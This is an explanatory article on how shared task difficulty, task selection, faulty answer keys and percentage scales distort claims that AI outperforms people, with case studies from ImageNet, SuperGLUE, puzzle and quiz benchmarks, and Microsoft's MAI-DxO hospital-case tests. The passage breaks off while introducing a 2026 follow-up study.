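# How Shared Task Difficulty Distorts Claims That AI Outperforms People

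## What a test of AI against people consists of

Researchers often judge an AI system by giving it and a group of people the same tasks and comparing their scores. They have done this with photographs, hospital cases, programming problems, legal questions and forecasts. If the system scores higher, the public tends to hear only that AI beats doctors, or that AI beats programmers. These are *superiority claims*, statements that an AI system outperforms people, based on a measured difference in score.

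A test of AI against people consists of tasks and an *answer key*, the set of answers or rules used to decide which responses are correct. The people who took the test are the *comparison group*, and their score is the *human baseline*. A useful description of the group states their profession and experience and how the researchers recruited them. The test's conditions include how long each side had, what it could look up and how much it knew about the case. In a *closed-book* test, people work without the search engines and reference works that they have in an *open-book* test. *Context* is the knowledge of the patient, codebase, client or situation that a working professional would have but a test may leave out.

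The comparison between AI and people can be scored as a gap or as an odds ratio. The *gap* is the AI score minus the human score, in percentage points, so it is positive when the AI did better. The *odds ratio* is the AI's odds of success (successes divided by failures) divided by the people's odds. Making a test harder can change these two measures differently.

A *shared condition* is one that both the people and the AI face, such as a time limit, missing information in a patient's file or an ambiguous question. It can still affect the two sides differently. A ten-minute limit can make a test much harder for a person but may not affect a program that answers in seconds. When a shared condition lowers one side's score more than the other's, the test has an *unequal effect*. A model has a one-sided advantage if its training data included the test answers, as does a person who helped write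 the answer key. Testers can correct for a one-sided advantage by removing it, but with a shared condition there may be nothing to remove, and they have to work out how it affected each side.

When people and an AI face the same difficulty in a test, the difference in their scores partly reflects ability and perhaps partly reflects which side the difficulty hurt more. Correcting for this can favour either side, since some conditions make the AI look better and others make people look better. Some AI advantages are large under every condition that researchers have tested, so unfair conditions do not explain them. It also matters whether people would meet the same condition at work, as an emergency doctor does when deciding with half the patient's history missing.

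### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

A well-documented early example comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. From 2010, an annual contest compared image recognition programs on 1,000 of those categories. Contestants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, and the organisers tested the programs on another 100,000 whose labels they kept secret. A program made five guesses for each test photograph and failed if none matched the single label in the answer key. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs on which a program failed. The winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

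To compare AI with people, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and let a person pick five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the team relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

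The well-known human error rate on ImageNet is the first of those two numbers, the score of one person. That person was Karpathy, a co-author of the study that reported it. In the original comparison he did better than the network GoogLeNet, getting 5.1% of 1,500 photographs wrong while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.022).

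Because the person and GoogLeNet labelled the same photographs, their results can be compared task by task, in a *paired comparison*. Both were right on 1,352 photographs and both were wrong on 30. Only one was right on the other 118, and the reported error rates imply that the person was right on about 72 of those and GoogLeNet on about 46.

The person and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. Of the person's 76 or so, 28 came from fine distinctions, typically between breeds of dog (the contest had more than 120 of them), and 18 from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet made 22 mistakes on very small or thin objects, where the person made none. Some photographs were crowded with objects from many categories, with little to indicate which one the answer key named. Both faced this difficulty, but GoogLeNet made 24 mistakes because of it and the person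 made 12. Russakovsky and colleagues suggest that people can sometimes tell which object the photographer cared about.

### The announcements of 2015

In February 2015 two companies reported error rates below the human rate of 5.1%. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% for a Microsoft system and said that, to their knowledge, it was the first result to surpass human-level performance on the challenge. At Google, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reported 4.8%, "exceeding the accuracy of human raters".

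Microsoft's gap was 0.16 of a percentage point, an odds ratio of about 1.03, or two or three photographs in 1,500. The person's 5.1% error rate has a sampling margin of roughly one point either way, so the data could not have shown which side was better. The two sides also took slightly different tests, since Microsoft's system labelled all 100,000 test photographs and the person labelled a random 1,500 of them. The system combined the outputs of six models, while the person worked alone. Russakovsky and colleagues had roughly estimated how well people might do in combination. At least one of their two annotators was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 photographs that both labelled, against an error of 4.9% for GoogLeNet. The 2.4% figure is optimistic because it assumes that somebody always picks the better of two answers, but it suggests that much of the human error was individual.

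Kaiming He and colleagues were careful about most of this. They described how the human figure was obtained and warned that a better score on this dataset did not mean that machines see better than people in general, since programs still failed on cases that are trivial for a person. The company's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel, 2015), repeated the warning, but only after saying that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people", although the human figure came from one annotator.

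The year in which machines passed people on ImageNet depends on the comparison group. The research group AI Impacts had five untrained people try the same task without a time limit, and their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. By that standard, machines pulled ahead in 2012, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Machines beat the second annotator's 12.0% error rate in 2013, when the contest winner reached 11.7%. None of these three comparison groups is a representative sample of humanity, and AI Impacts did not claim that its five people were.

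The same spring also produced a clear example of a one-sided advantage. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) recounts that the Chinese company Baidu announced an error of 4.58% and then had to withdraw the claim. ImageNet (2015) told contestants that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit answers to the test server at least 200 times, against a limit of two submissions a week. With that many tries, a team can keep whichever version scores best on the secret photographs and use the scores to guide further research. The annotators had no such feedback, so this was not a difficulty that both sides shared. The organisers did not try to correct the number for it, but declared the number not directly comparable and asked Baidu to stay away for 12 months.

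### Measuring people and models again

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) revised ImageNet's answer key in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. The original key allows only one label per photograph, and the choice is often arbitrary. For example, a photograph of people in suits and gowns is labeled "picket fence" because there is one in the background. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem but creates another. A program shown a turtle can be sure of a point by naming all five kinds of turtle on the list. Three of the researchers reviewed every distinct answer that 72 models had given on 40,683 photographs, 182,597 answers in all, and marked each as right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the photographs in ImageNet's validation set had more than one correct label. Under the new key, people and programs each make one guess per photograph, and any correct label counts.

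Five people then trained for the task, wrote a guide to telling similar categories apart, and labelled 2,000 photographs over 28 days, with 100 example pictures per category to consult. Half of the photographs came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a second test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models had scored 11 to 14% lower on ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues attributed to slightly "harder" images.

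| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model (FixRes) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Older model (ResNet-50) | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
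| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original photographs, the best model of 2020 beat two of the five people and lost to three, though only narrowly to person D. Person E did better than the model in a paired test (p = 0.037). All five people beat the early 2015 models behind the announcements, by 3 to 9 points.

The choice of tasks can change which side scores higher. The model beat person A, the weakest of the five people, by 3.6 points over all the ImageNet photographs, but person A beat the model by 2.0 points over the 590 categories of inanimate objects. The only difference is that the second comparison leaves out the animals, most importantly the dogs. All five people missed the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The model and the people were both tested on the 118 dog breeds, which lowered the people's scores more, though it is fair to ask whether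 the breeds belong in a test of seeing.

The second test set had the reverse effect, since it was harder mainly for models. The best model lost 5.9 points on it, while no person's score changed by as much as one point, so the gap between the model and person E went from −1.8 to −6.9 points. People also scored close to the maximum on objects. Every test has a *floor and ceiling*, the lowest and highest scores it can register, and real differences in ability look small near either one. Person C scored 99.8%, so a better observer could score at most 0.2 points higher.

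Some of the study's weaknesses favour the people. All five labelers were authors, and three had already seen the test photographs and their labels while helping to write the answer key. Those three avoided the data for six months to help them forget it, and persons D and E, who had never seen the photographs, still finished above the best model. Other weaknesses favour the model, which had trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. Shankar and colleagues also think that people with longer training would have done better.

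Other researchers have continued to find faults in the answer key. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, which is more than the 5.1% human error rate. Russakovsky and colleagues had counted only about 5 wrong labels among their 1,500 photographs, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes another rebuilt key, which drops 3,163 photographs because no proposed label passed review. Correcting the key does not always favor people. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports a later check of the mistakes that models still made on photographs with several labels. Nearly half were valid answers, while about 40% were plainly wrong to a human reviewer.

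All of this is history. The systems date from 2015 and 2020, and nobody should take the table as a measure of current models.

### "Superhuman" reading

Something similar happened in language research with SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks from 2019. Within a few years, the best systems scored above the human baseline on six of them. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the baselines were produced. On most tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions, in one case 100 out of 3,245, while the systems answered them all. Some of the human workers earned as little as $3.60 an hour.

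The answer keys also had faults, which hurt people's scores more than the systems'. In one task a speaker says, "I don't think they should abolish it", and the test-taker must judge the statement that they should abolish it. The keyed answer is "false", but a careful reader may well answer that the matter is open, because one speaker's doubt doesn't settle it. A system trained on examples from the same source can learn that "I don't think" goes with "false" and give the keyed answer. Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier study of SuperGLUE's predecessor in which the comparison shifted in people's favour by more than 3 points on average when the researchers kept only the questions on which all five annotators agreed. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because removing questions that people disagree on is bound to raise people's scores. But on some tasks the systems' scores fell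 on the remaining questions, which is hard to explain unless the systems had learned quirks of the data.

Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the systems of the time had superhuman language understanding. They added that, without results from a properly built test, they could not claim that people were better either.

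## How equal difficulty can change the measured gap

The best model of 2020 fell further behind person E on ImageNet's second set of photographs, perhaps because that set was especially hard for the model. But a gap in percentage points can also grow or shrink because the test got harder by the same amount for everybody, because of how the testers chose the tasks, or because the answer key is wrong. A reader can't tell which of these happened from two percentages alone.

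### The percentage scale

Psychologists who design exams have a standard way of separating how good a person is from how hard a question is. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It puts the solver's ability and the task's difficulty on the same scale and gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

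A solver's probability of success depends only on the difference between their ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the solver succeeds half the time. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 0% on harder tasks and 100% on easier ones. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares AI models with children on cognitive tasks, scores the children with this formula rather than by their percentage of correct answers.

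Suppose an AI has an ability of 2 and a person has an ability of 1. Their scores then depend on task difficulty as follows.

| Difficulty | AI score | Human score | Gap (points) | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 3 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15 | 1.20 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 15 | 2.26 | 2.7 |
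| 5 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 3 | 2.64 | 2.7 |

The AI is better than the person by exactly one unit of ability in every row, yet the gap between their scores ranges from 3 to 24 points. The gap is widest on tasks of medium difficulty and nearly disappears when scores are close to 0% or 100%. The ratio of the AI's score to the person's, however, keeps growing as the tasks get harder. Someone who wanted an impressive headline could choose the difficulty to suit the measure, reporting either that the AI succeeds 2.6 times as often as the person on the hardest tasks or that it makes 62% fewer mistakes on the easiest.

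Under the Rasch model, the odds of success are exp(ability − difficulty). Dividing the AI's odds by the person's cancels the shared difficulty, so if the AI's ability is 2 and the person's is 1, the odds ratio is exp(2 − 1), or about 2.7, at any difficulty.

This works only when the tasks are equally hard or the analysis goes task by task. Suppose half of a test has difficulty −2 and the other half has difficulty 5. The AI then scores 51.5% overall and the person scores 48.5%, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.1. Nearly everyone passes the easy half and fails the hard half, so the totals contain little information about who is better. An odds ratio calculated from two published percentages can therefore be far too small, even if the Rasch model is exactly right.

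The general problem is much older than language models. Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when making a test harder lowers people's scores more than an AI's. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people had to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The share of right answers fell further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in the other. This difference alone can't show in which condition people forget faster, because the share of right answers is only an indirect measure of how much information is left in memory, and the curve connecting the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves. Under two of them, people forgot faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under another, they forgot at the same rate in both conditions, and under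 the last, they forgot more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

Loftus concluded that, if all we know is that the curve always rises, an interaction is safe to interpret only when the lines cross, meaning that the order of the results reverses. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped does not help, because it bends one way near the bottom and the other way near the top. If researchers know the exact formula, they can convert the percentages and analyze the converted numbers. Someone who trusts the Rasch model does this by switching to log odds (the logarithm of the odds).

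Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from Loftus. On a 100-kilometre drive, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two increases are equal in speed but not in time saved. Their survey of the field found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's article. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, extend the warning to scales with floors and ceilings, which include percentage scores.

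The ImageNet results include both kinds of interaction. Person A was behind the model over all the original photographs but ahead on objects. Sampling error aside, no change of scale can remove that reversal. Person E was ahead of the model on both sets of photographs, with odds of a right answer 1.7 times the model's on the original set and 3.2 times the model's on the second. So if the Rasch formula is right, the second set was harder for the model in particular. A different scale could remove this interaction, but it would have to treat person E's drop of 0.8 points as equal to the model's drop of 5.9, which seems hard to justify.

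A fair objection is that some decisions depend on the percentages themselves. Loftus used percentages only as evidence about memory, but a hospital deciding who should read its scans cares how many patients get a wrong diagnosis, which the percentage measures directly. If the AI scores 98.2% and the doctors 95.3%, about three more patients in a hundred get the right diagnosis with the AI, and the odds ratio of 2.7 doesn't change that. The scale becomes a problem when somebody expects a gap measured at one level of difficulty to hold at another, or reads it as the amount by which AI is better.

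### When a condition costs one side more

So far both sides have faced the same increase in difficulty, but a shared condition often adds more difficulty for one side than for the other. For example, the AI and the person from the table score 88.1% and 73.1% on tasks of difficulty 0, and adding a time limit could raise the difficulty more for one of them.

| Cost of the condition, in units of difficulty | AI score | Human score | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
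| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15 | 2.7 |
| 2 for both | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 2 for the person only | 88.1% | 26.9% | 61 | 20.1 |
| 2 for the AI only | 50.0% | 73.1% | −23 | 0.4 |

Added difficulty that affects the person and the AI equally widens the gap from 15 to 23 points but does not change the odds ratio. Difficulty that affects only the person quadruples the gap, and difficulty that affects only the AI puts the person ahead. If the odds ratio changes a lot when testers add a condition to the same tasks, the condition probably added more difficulty for one side than for the other.

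The best evidence that the same difficulty can lower some scores more than others comes from comparing language models with each other. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes the idea of task demands from psychological research on children. Task demands are difficulties in a test other than the ability being tested. A child who has that ability may still fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards a named object long before they can say the word. In an arithmetic test, turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

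Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on harder and easier versions of tasks that measure the same abilities. In two of the four domains, the harder version required the model to produce an answer, and the easier one compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of answers. In one of these problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. In the other two domains, grammar and next-word prediction, the harder version required the model to answer a written question, and the easier one measured the probability the model gave to a sentence or word.

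The extra demands generally lowered performance, and they tended to lower it more for smaller models. This interaction was statistically significant in three of the four domains, but not for problems like the one about the coat. In the Pythia family of models, size made little difference. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training in two of the domains, and the easier version revealed its abilities earlier. They measured most of these differences in log odds, and those for word prediction in log probability, so the result is not simply a product of the percentage scale. Log odds are also a scale, however, so Loftus's point still applies to them.

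Hu and Frank tested no people, so their result doesn't show whether a given condition lowers people's performance more than AI's. But it is hard to assume the effect would be equal, since the same change in format often lowered performance by different amounts even among models from the same family. When people and AI are compared, the side that is weaker at the task itself need not be the one whose performance drops more. Whether a condition is an extra demand also depends on what the test is meant to measure. For example, speed is an extra demand in a test of medical knowledge but part of the skill in a test of emergency medicine.

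### Choosing the hard tasks

Testers have good reason to prefer hard tasks, since a test that everybody passes cannot rank anyone. But how they decide which tasks are hard can determine the result. Suppose an AI and a person each pass 600 of 1,000 tasks, and a tester keeps only the 400 that the person failed. The person scores 0% on those by construction. If the AI failed the same tasks, it scores 0% too. If its failures are unrelated to the person's, it passes 60% of them and appears far superior, even though the two did equally well on the full set.

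Real cases fall in between. Suppose each side has a 90% chance of passing each of 500 easy tasks and a 30% chance of passing each of 500 hard ones. Each side still passes 60% overall. The person fails about 50 easy tasks and 350 hard ones, and the AI passes about 150 of those 400, or 37.5%. If luck on the day decided which tasks the person failed, the same person would also score about 37.5% on a second attempt. Much of the AI's apparent superiority comes from counting the person's first attempt, which was also used to choose the tasks. Testers can avoid this by giving the chosen tasks to new people.

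*The Shared Word* (2026) reports a real case with Dutch word puzzles. All three human judgments were wrong on 43 of 200 puzzles, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single cause. The model did solve most of them, but the human score is 0% partly because the puzzles were grouped by how many human judgments were correct. Three other people would probably have solved some. Most models did better on puzzles that more people had solved. For example, Aya Expanse 32B, a much weaker model, went from 17.8% on the puzzles that nobody solved to 46.8% on those with three correct judgments, so its failures overlapped with people's.

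How much the failures of people and models overlap depends on the subject. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with records of how students had done on exam questions. The medical questions came from the United States licensing exam, and more than 300 medical students had tried each one. The share of these questions that more than 90% of the models solved was 75.6% overall and 70.4% among the third that students found hardest, so picking questions that were hard for students made the exam only slightly harder for models. In the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test, the same share fell further, from 54.6% to 32.2%. The medical results suggest that when studies choose hospital cases that doctors find difficult, those cases may be only slightly harder than others for models.

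At the other extreme, people and models sometimes fail in the same way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that both made similar mistakes when changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect changed the right answer. On such problems, selecting the ones that people fail would favor an AI much less.

Selection can also favour people. Many recent benchmarks drop the questions that a panel of models answers correctly, as *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) recounts, and scoring the same models on the remaining questions is a form of circular analysis. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) selects questions in two ways that both help people. Its writers composed every candidate question to make models fail, and the organisers then removed those that fewer than three of four human raters had solved. Suppose that all the questions are equally hard and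 each rater has an 80% chance of solving each one. The raters' accuracy on the questions left after the second step would be 87.5%, even though nobody's ability had changed. This filtering makes sense for a test meant to collect questions that people find easy, but a human score recorded before it would need a fresh check afterwards.

### Faulty answer keys

Mistakes in an answer key can hide a large difference between AI and people. Suppose that an AI truly gets 95% of tasks right and people get 85%, so people make three times as many errors. Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks are impossible to get right, because the key is wrong or the question makes no sense. The scores become 85.5% and 76.5%. The gap shrinks only from 10 points to 9, but the error rates rise to 14.5% and 23.5%, so people now appear to make only 1.6 times as many errors. The odds ratio falls from 3.4 to 1.8, which makes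 it less stable here than the gap in points. If the testers know what share of the tasks is faulty, they can leave that share out of the total and recover the true scores. Chance limits forecasting scores in a similar way, because even an ideal forecaster will sometimes favour the wrong outcome.

This calculation assumes that neither people nor the AI get credit for the faulty tasks. A system that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answer key may still get credit for some of them, as seems to have happened with some language tasks in SuperGLUE. If the AI in the example gets credit for half of the faulty tasks and people for none, the scores are 90.5% and 76.5%, and the gap grows to 14 points.

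Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, measured how often people agree with official answers. They had 117 people rate 30 items from each of nine benchmarks. On average, the ratings matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark in that task, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is officially labelled unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. A system that reproduced every official answer would beat people by about 30 points across these benchmarks without necessarily understanding anyone better. Ying and colleagues chose subjective topics such as irony and morality, so their results are no reason to expect the same rate of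 disagreement in mathematics or medicine.

Disagreement with the key also does not prove that the key is wrong. A reviewer checked 248 human answers marked incorrect on questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and found that 244 were the rater's own mistakes. Someone has to look at the questions, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proposes saving time by using unusual patterns of right and wrong responses to choose which ones experts should review.

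### Whether people and AI find the same tasks hard

The Rasch model gives each task a single difficulty that applies to every solver. If the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for AI, no single difficulty applies to both, and it is unclear what "equal difficulty" would mean.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles to 104 American adults and to three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. There were 20 puzzles from each of five families:

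- Arithmetic: combine four numbers to make 24.
- Maze: find a shortest path.
- Rooks: place pieces on a board so that no two share a row or column.
- Minesweeper: find a square that must be safe, or one that must hold a mine.
- Sudoku: place one digit without breaking the rules.

People were right on 90.5% of their attempts and the models on at least 98%, so scores were a weak guide to which puzzles were harder. Wang and colleagues instead compared puzzles by the effort they took. They measured people's effort by the median time taken to reach a correct answer, and models' effort by the median number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working towards its answer.

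Within a family of puzzles, those that took people more effort generally took models more effort too. The average correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude, about as high as the correlations between models. But when Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models were negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.32, while those between models were still 0.76 or above. Arithmetic took people the most effort and every model the least, while mazes took the models the most effort and were easier than average for people. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

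Time and tokens are different quantities, and effort on a correct answer differs from the risk of a wrong one. Some of the correlations within families are also uncertain, since each is based on only 20 puzzles. For example, the correlation between people and GPT on Sudoku was 0.17, with a margin of error from −0.32 to 0.58. The reversal between families is better supported, because it appears in all three models and accuracy data from another test show a similar pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%), while models scored 98% on the former and 83% on the latter. People and models did not answer exactly the same questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

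Other studies also find partial agreement. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between the difficulty that people assign to mathematics problems and the accuracy of models on them, so problems that people rate as harder tend to be harder for models too. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared several human measures of difficulty with difficulty for models and found little or no positive correlation in most datasets. When Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to their 21 models, the resulting difficulties correlated only weakly with the students' difficulties, at 0.13 to 0.39. The lowest figure, for the medical exam, is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly all the models solved three quarters of the questions, which left little variation in difficulty.

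One answer is to replace the single difficulty with a separate difficulty for each kind of skill, each measured on a common scale. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, did this for quiz questions with a method called CAIMIRA, using more than 300,000 responses from 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems. CAIMIRA gives each solver five skills and each question five matching difficulties, plus five weights that add up to 1 and show how much the question depends on each skill. It subtracts difficulty from skill on each dimension, takes the weighted sum of the differences, and puts it through the same S-shaped curve as the Rasch model.

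In a simplified example with two skills, suppose that an AI has a skill of 2 at recalling facts and 0 at interpreting indirect clues, while a person has 1 at both, and that every question has a difficulty of 0. On questions that depend 80% on facts, the AI scores 83% and the person 73%. On questions that depend 80% on clues, the AI scores 60% and the person still scores 73%. Neither result distorts the other, and the total scores on a mixed test depend on how many questions of each kind the testers included.

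Gor and colleagues found a similar split. Large language models such as GPT-4-Turbo tended to beat people on questions about historical events, while people did better on questions that described something indirectly without naming it. Some of that human lead may come from combining players' answers. Because most players had answered only a few dozen questions, 15 of the 20 human "agents" were groups of 5 to 15 players whose answers were combined by majority vote. The researchers also report that GPT-4-Turbo matched individual players on complex indirect questions. The quiz questions had been public since 2011, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The systems are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models handle indirect clues.

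## Hard hospital cases, with and without reference works

No doctor can remember all of medicine, so doctors specialise, consult one another and look things up. A closed-book test of a lone doctor rules out the last two. It probably handicaps a language model much less, because the model has absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training. Microsoft's tests of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, give a rough measure of this unequal effect, because physicians have tried hard hospital cases both with and without reference works.

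### How the test works

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from the journal's clinicopathological conferences, in which doctors reason through a real patient's illness before they hear the confirmed diagnosis. Earlier studies mostly gave the AI the whole case at once. In SDBench, the solver starts with two or three sentences and must ask for everything else. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, has not improved with drugs. The solver can then ask about her history or physical examination, order a test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

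A language model called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) holds the full case file and answers the requests. It follows rules that physicians wrote, giving results for specific tests but refusing vague requests and never interpreting findings. Solvers often ask for something that is not in the published case. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that the results were unavailable, which hinted to solvers that they were on the wrong track. It now makes up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

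A judge model, OpenAI's o3, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. MAI-DxO also ran on o3 in the main results, so the same model produced and graded the diagnoses. But Microsoft's in-house physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from the AI and half from people. They disagreed with o3's grade on only five, and thought the grade was too strict in four of those, so any bias is too small to explain a gap of 60 points.

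The test also adds up the cost of each investigation, because otherwise a solver could order every scan and biopsy for every patient. A visit to a physician costs $300, however many questions the solver asks in a row, and prices for medical tests come from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel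 considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

### Twenty-one physicians without references

The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their requests to the same gatekeeper in a chat window. They had no time limit and could order as many tests as they liked, though the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case and completed about 36 cases each, or roughly seven hours of work. They got 19.9% of the cases right, and the best physician got 41%.

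MAI-DxO's score depended on how much it could spend. A low-budget version got 79.9% right at $2,396 per case, against $2,963 for the physicians. A version that combined the answers of several panels got 85.5% right at $7,184. Microsoft's announcement, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), put the success rate at up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians, and described the system as more cost-effective. The 85% version cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians did, though a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that it was cheaper. The cost-effectiveness claim is still defensible if measured by cost per correct diagnosis, which was about $8,400 for that version and $14,900 for the physicians.

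The announced scores also come from different sets of cases. The AI attempted all 304, while the physicians saw only the newest 56, which the researchers had kept hidden from the system's developers. This difference seems to have slightly understated the AI's advantage. On the same 56 cases, MAI-DxO got 47 right (83.9%), so the gap was 64 points and the odds ratio about 21. With so few cases, the AI's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which still leaves it far ahead. Most of the 56 cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory of the published answers is unlikely to explain the AI's score.

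Another difference was that the physicians asked questions and ordered tests one at a time, while the AI could request several at once. When the researchers limited the AI to one request at a time, its accuracy stayed at 83.9%.

Nori and colleagues gave three reasons for making the physicians work without references. The original cases are online, so a search could turn up the answer. Some search engines now show AI-written summaries, which might contain hints. And the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability, without a chatbot's help.

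The first two reasons concern a real leak, which any test with published answers has to address. The third changes what the test measures, because looking things up is part of a physician's job and banning it adds a demand unrelated to that job. Many critics made this point. New Savanna (2025), a blog, reproduced the objections of the physician Dominic Ng, who called the comparison rigged because the doctors could not search, open a medical database, ask a colleague or call a specialist. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* listed the same restrictions beside the 19.9%. The preprint concedes the point in its limitations section, where it calls the physicians' score a "first-order approximation".

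Speed may also have lowered the physicians' scores. Twelve minutes is very little time for a case that takes the journal several pages to describe, and physicians who spent more on investigations tended to be right more often, though with a lot of variation. The request to finish many cases gave them a reason to hurry, though no rule forced them to.

### What references changed

A new version of the study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The new version added two comparisons that the critics had wanted. One let physicians use textbooks and online references on the journal's hard cases. The other tested more typical cases, using 325 patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of American emergency department records.

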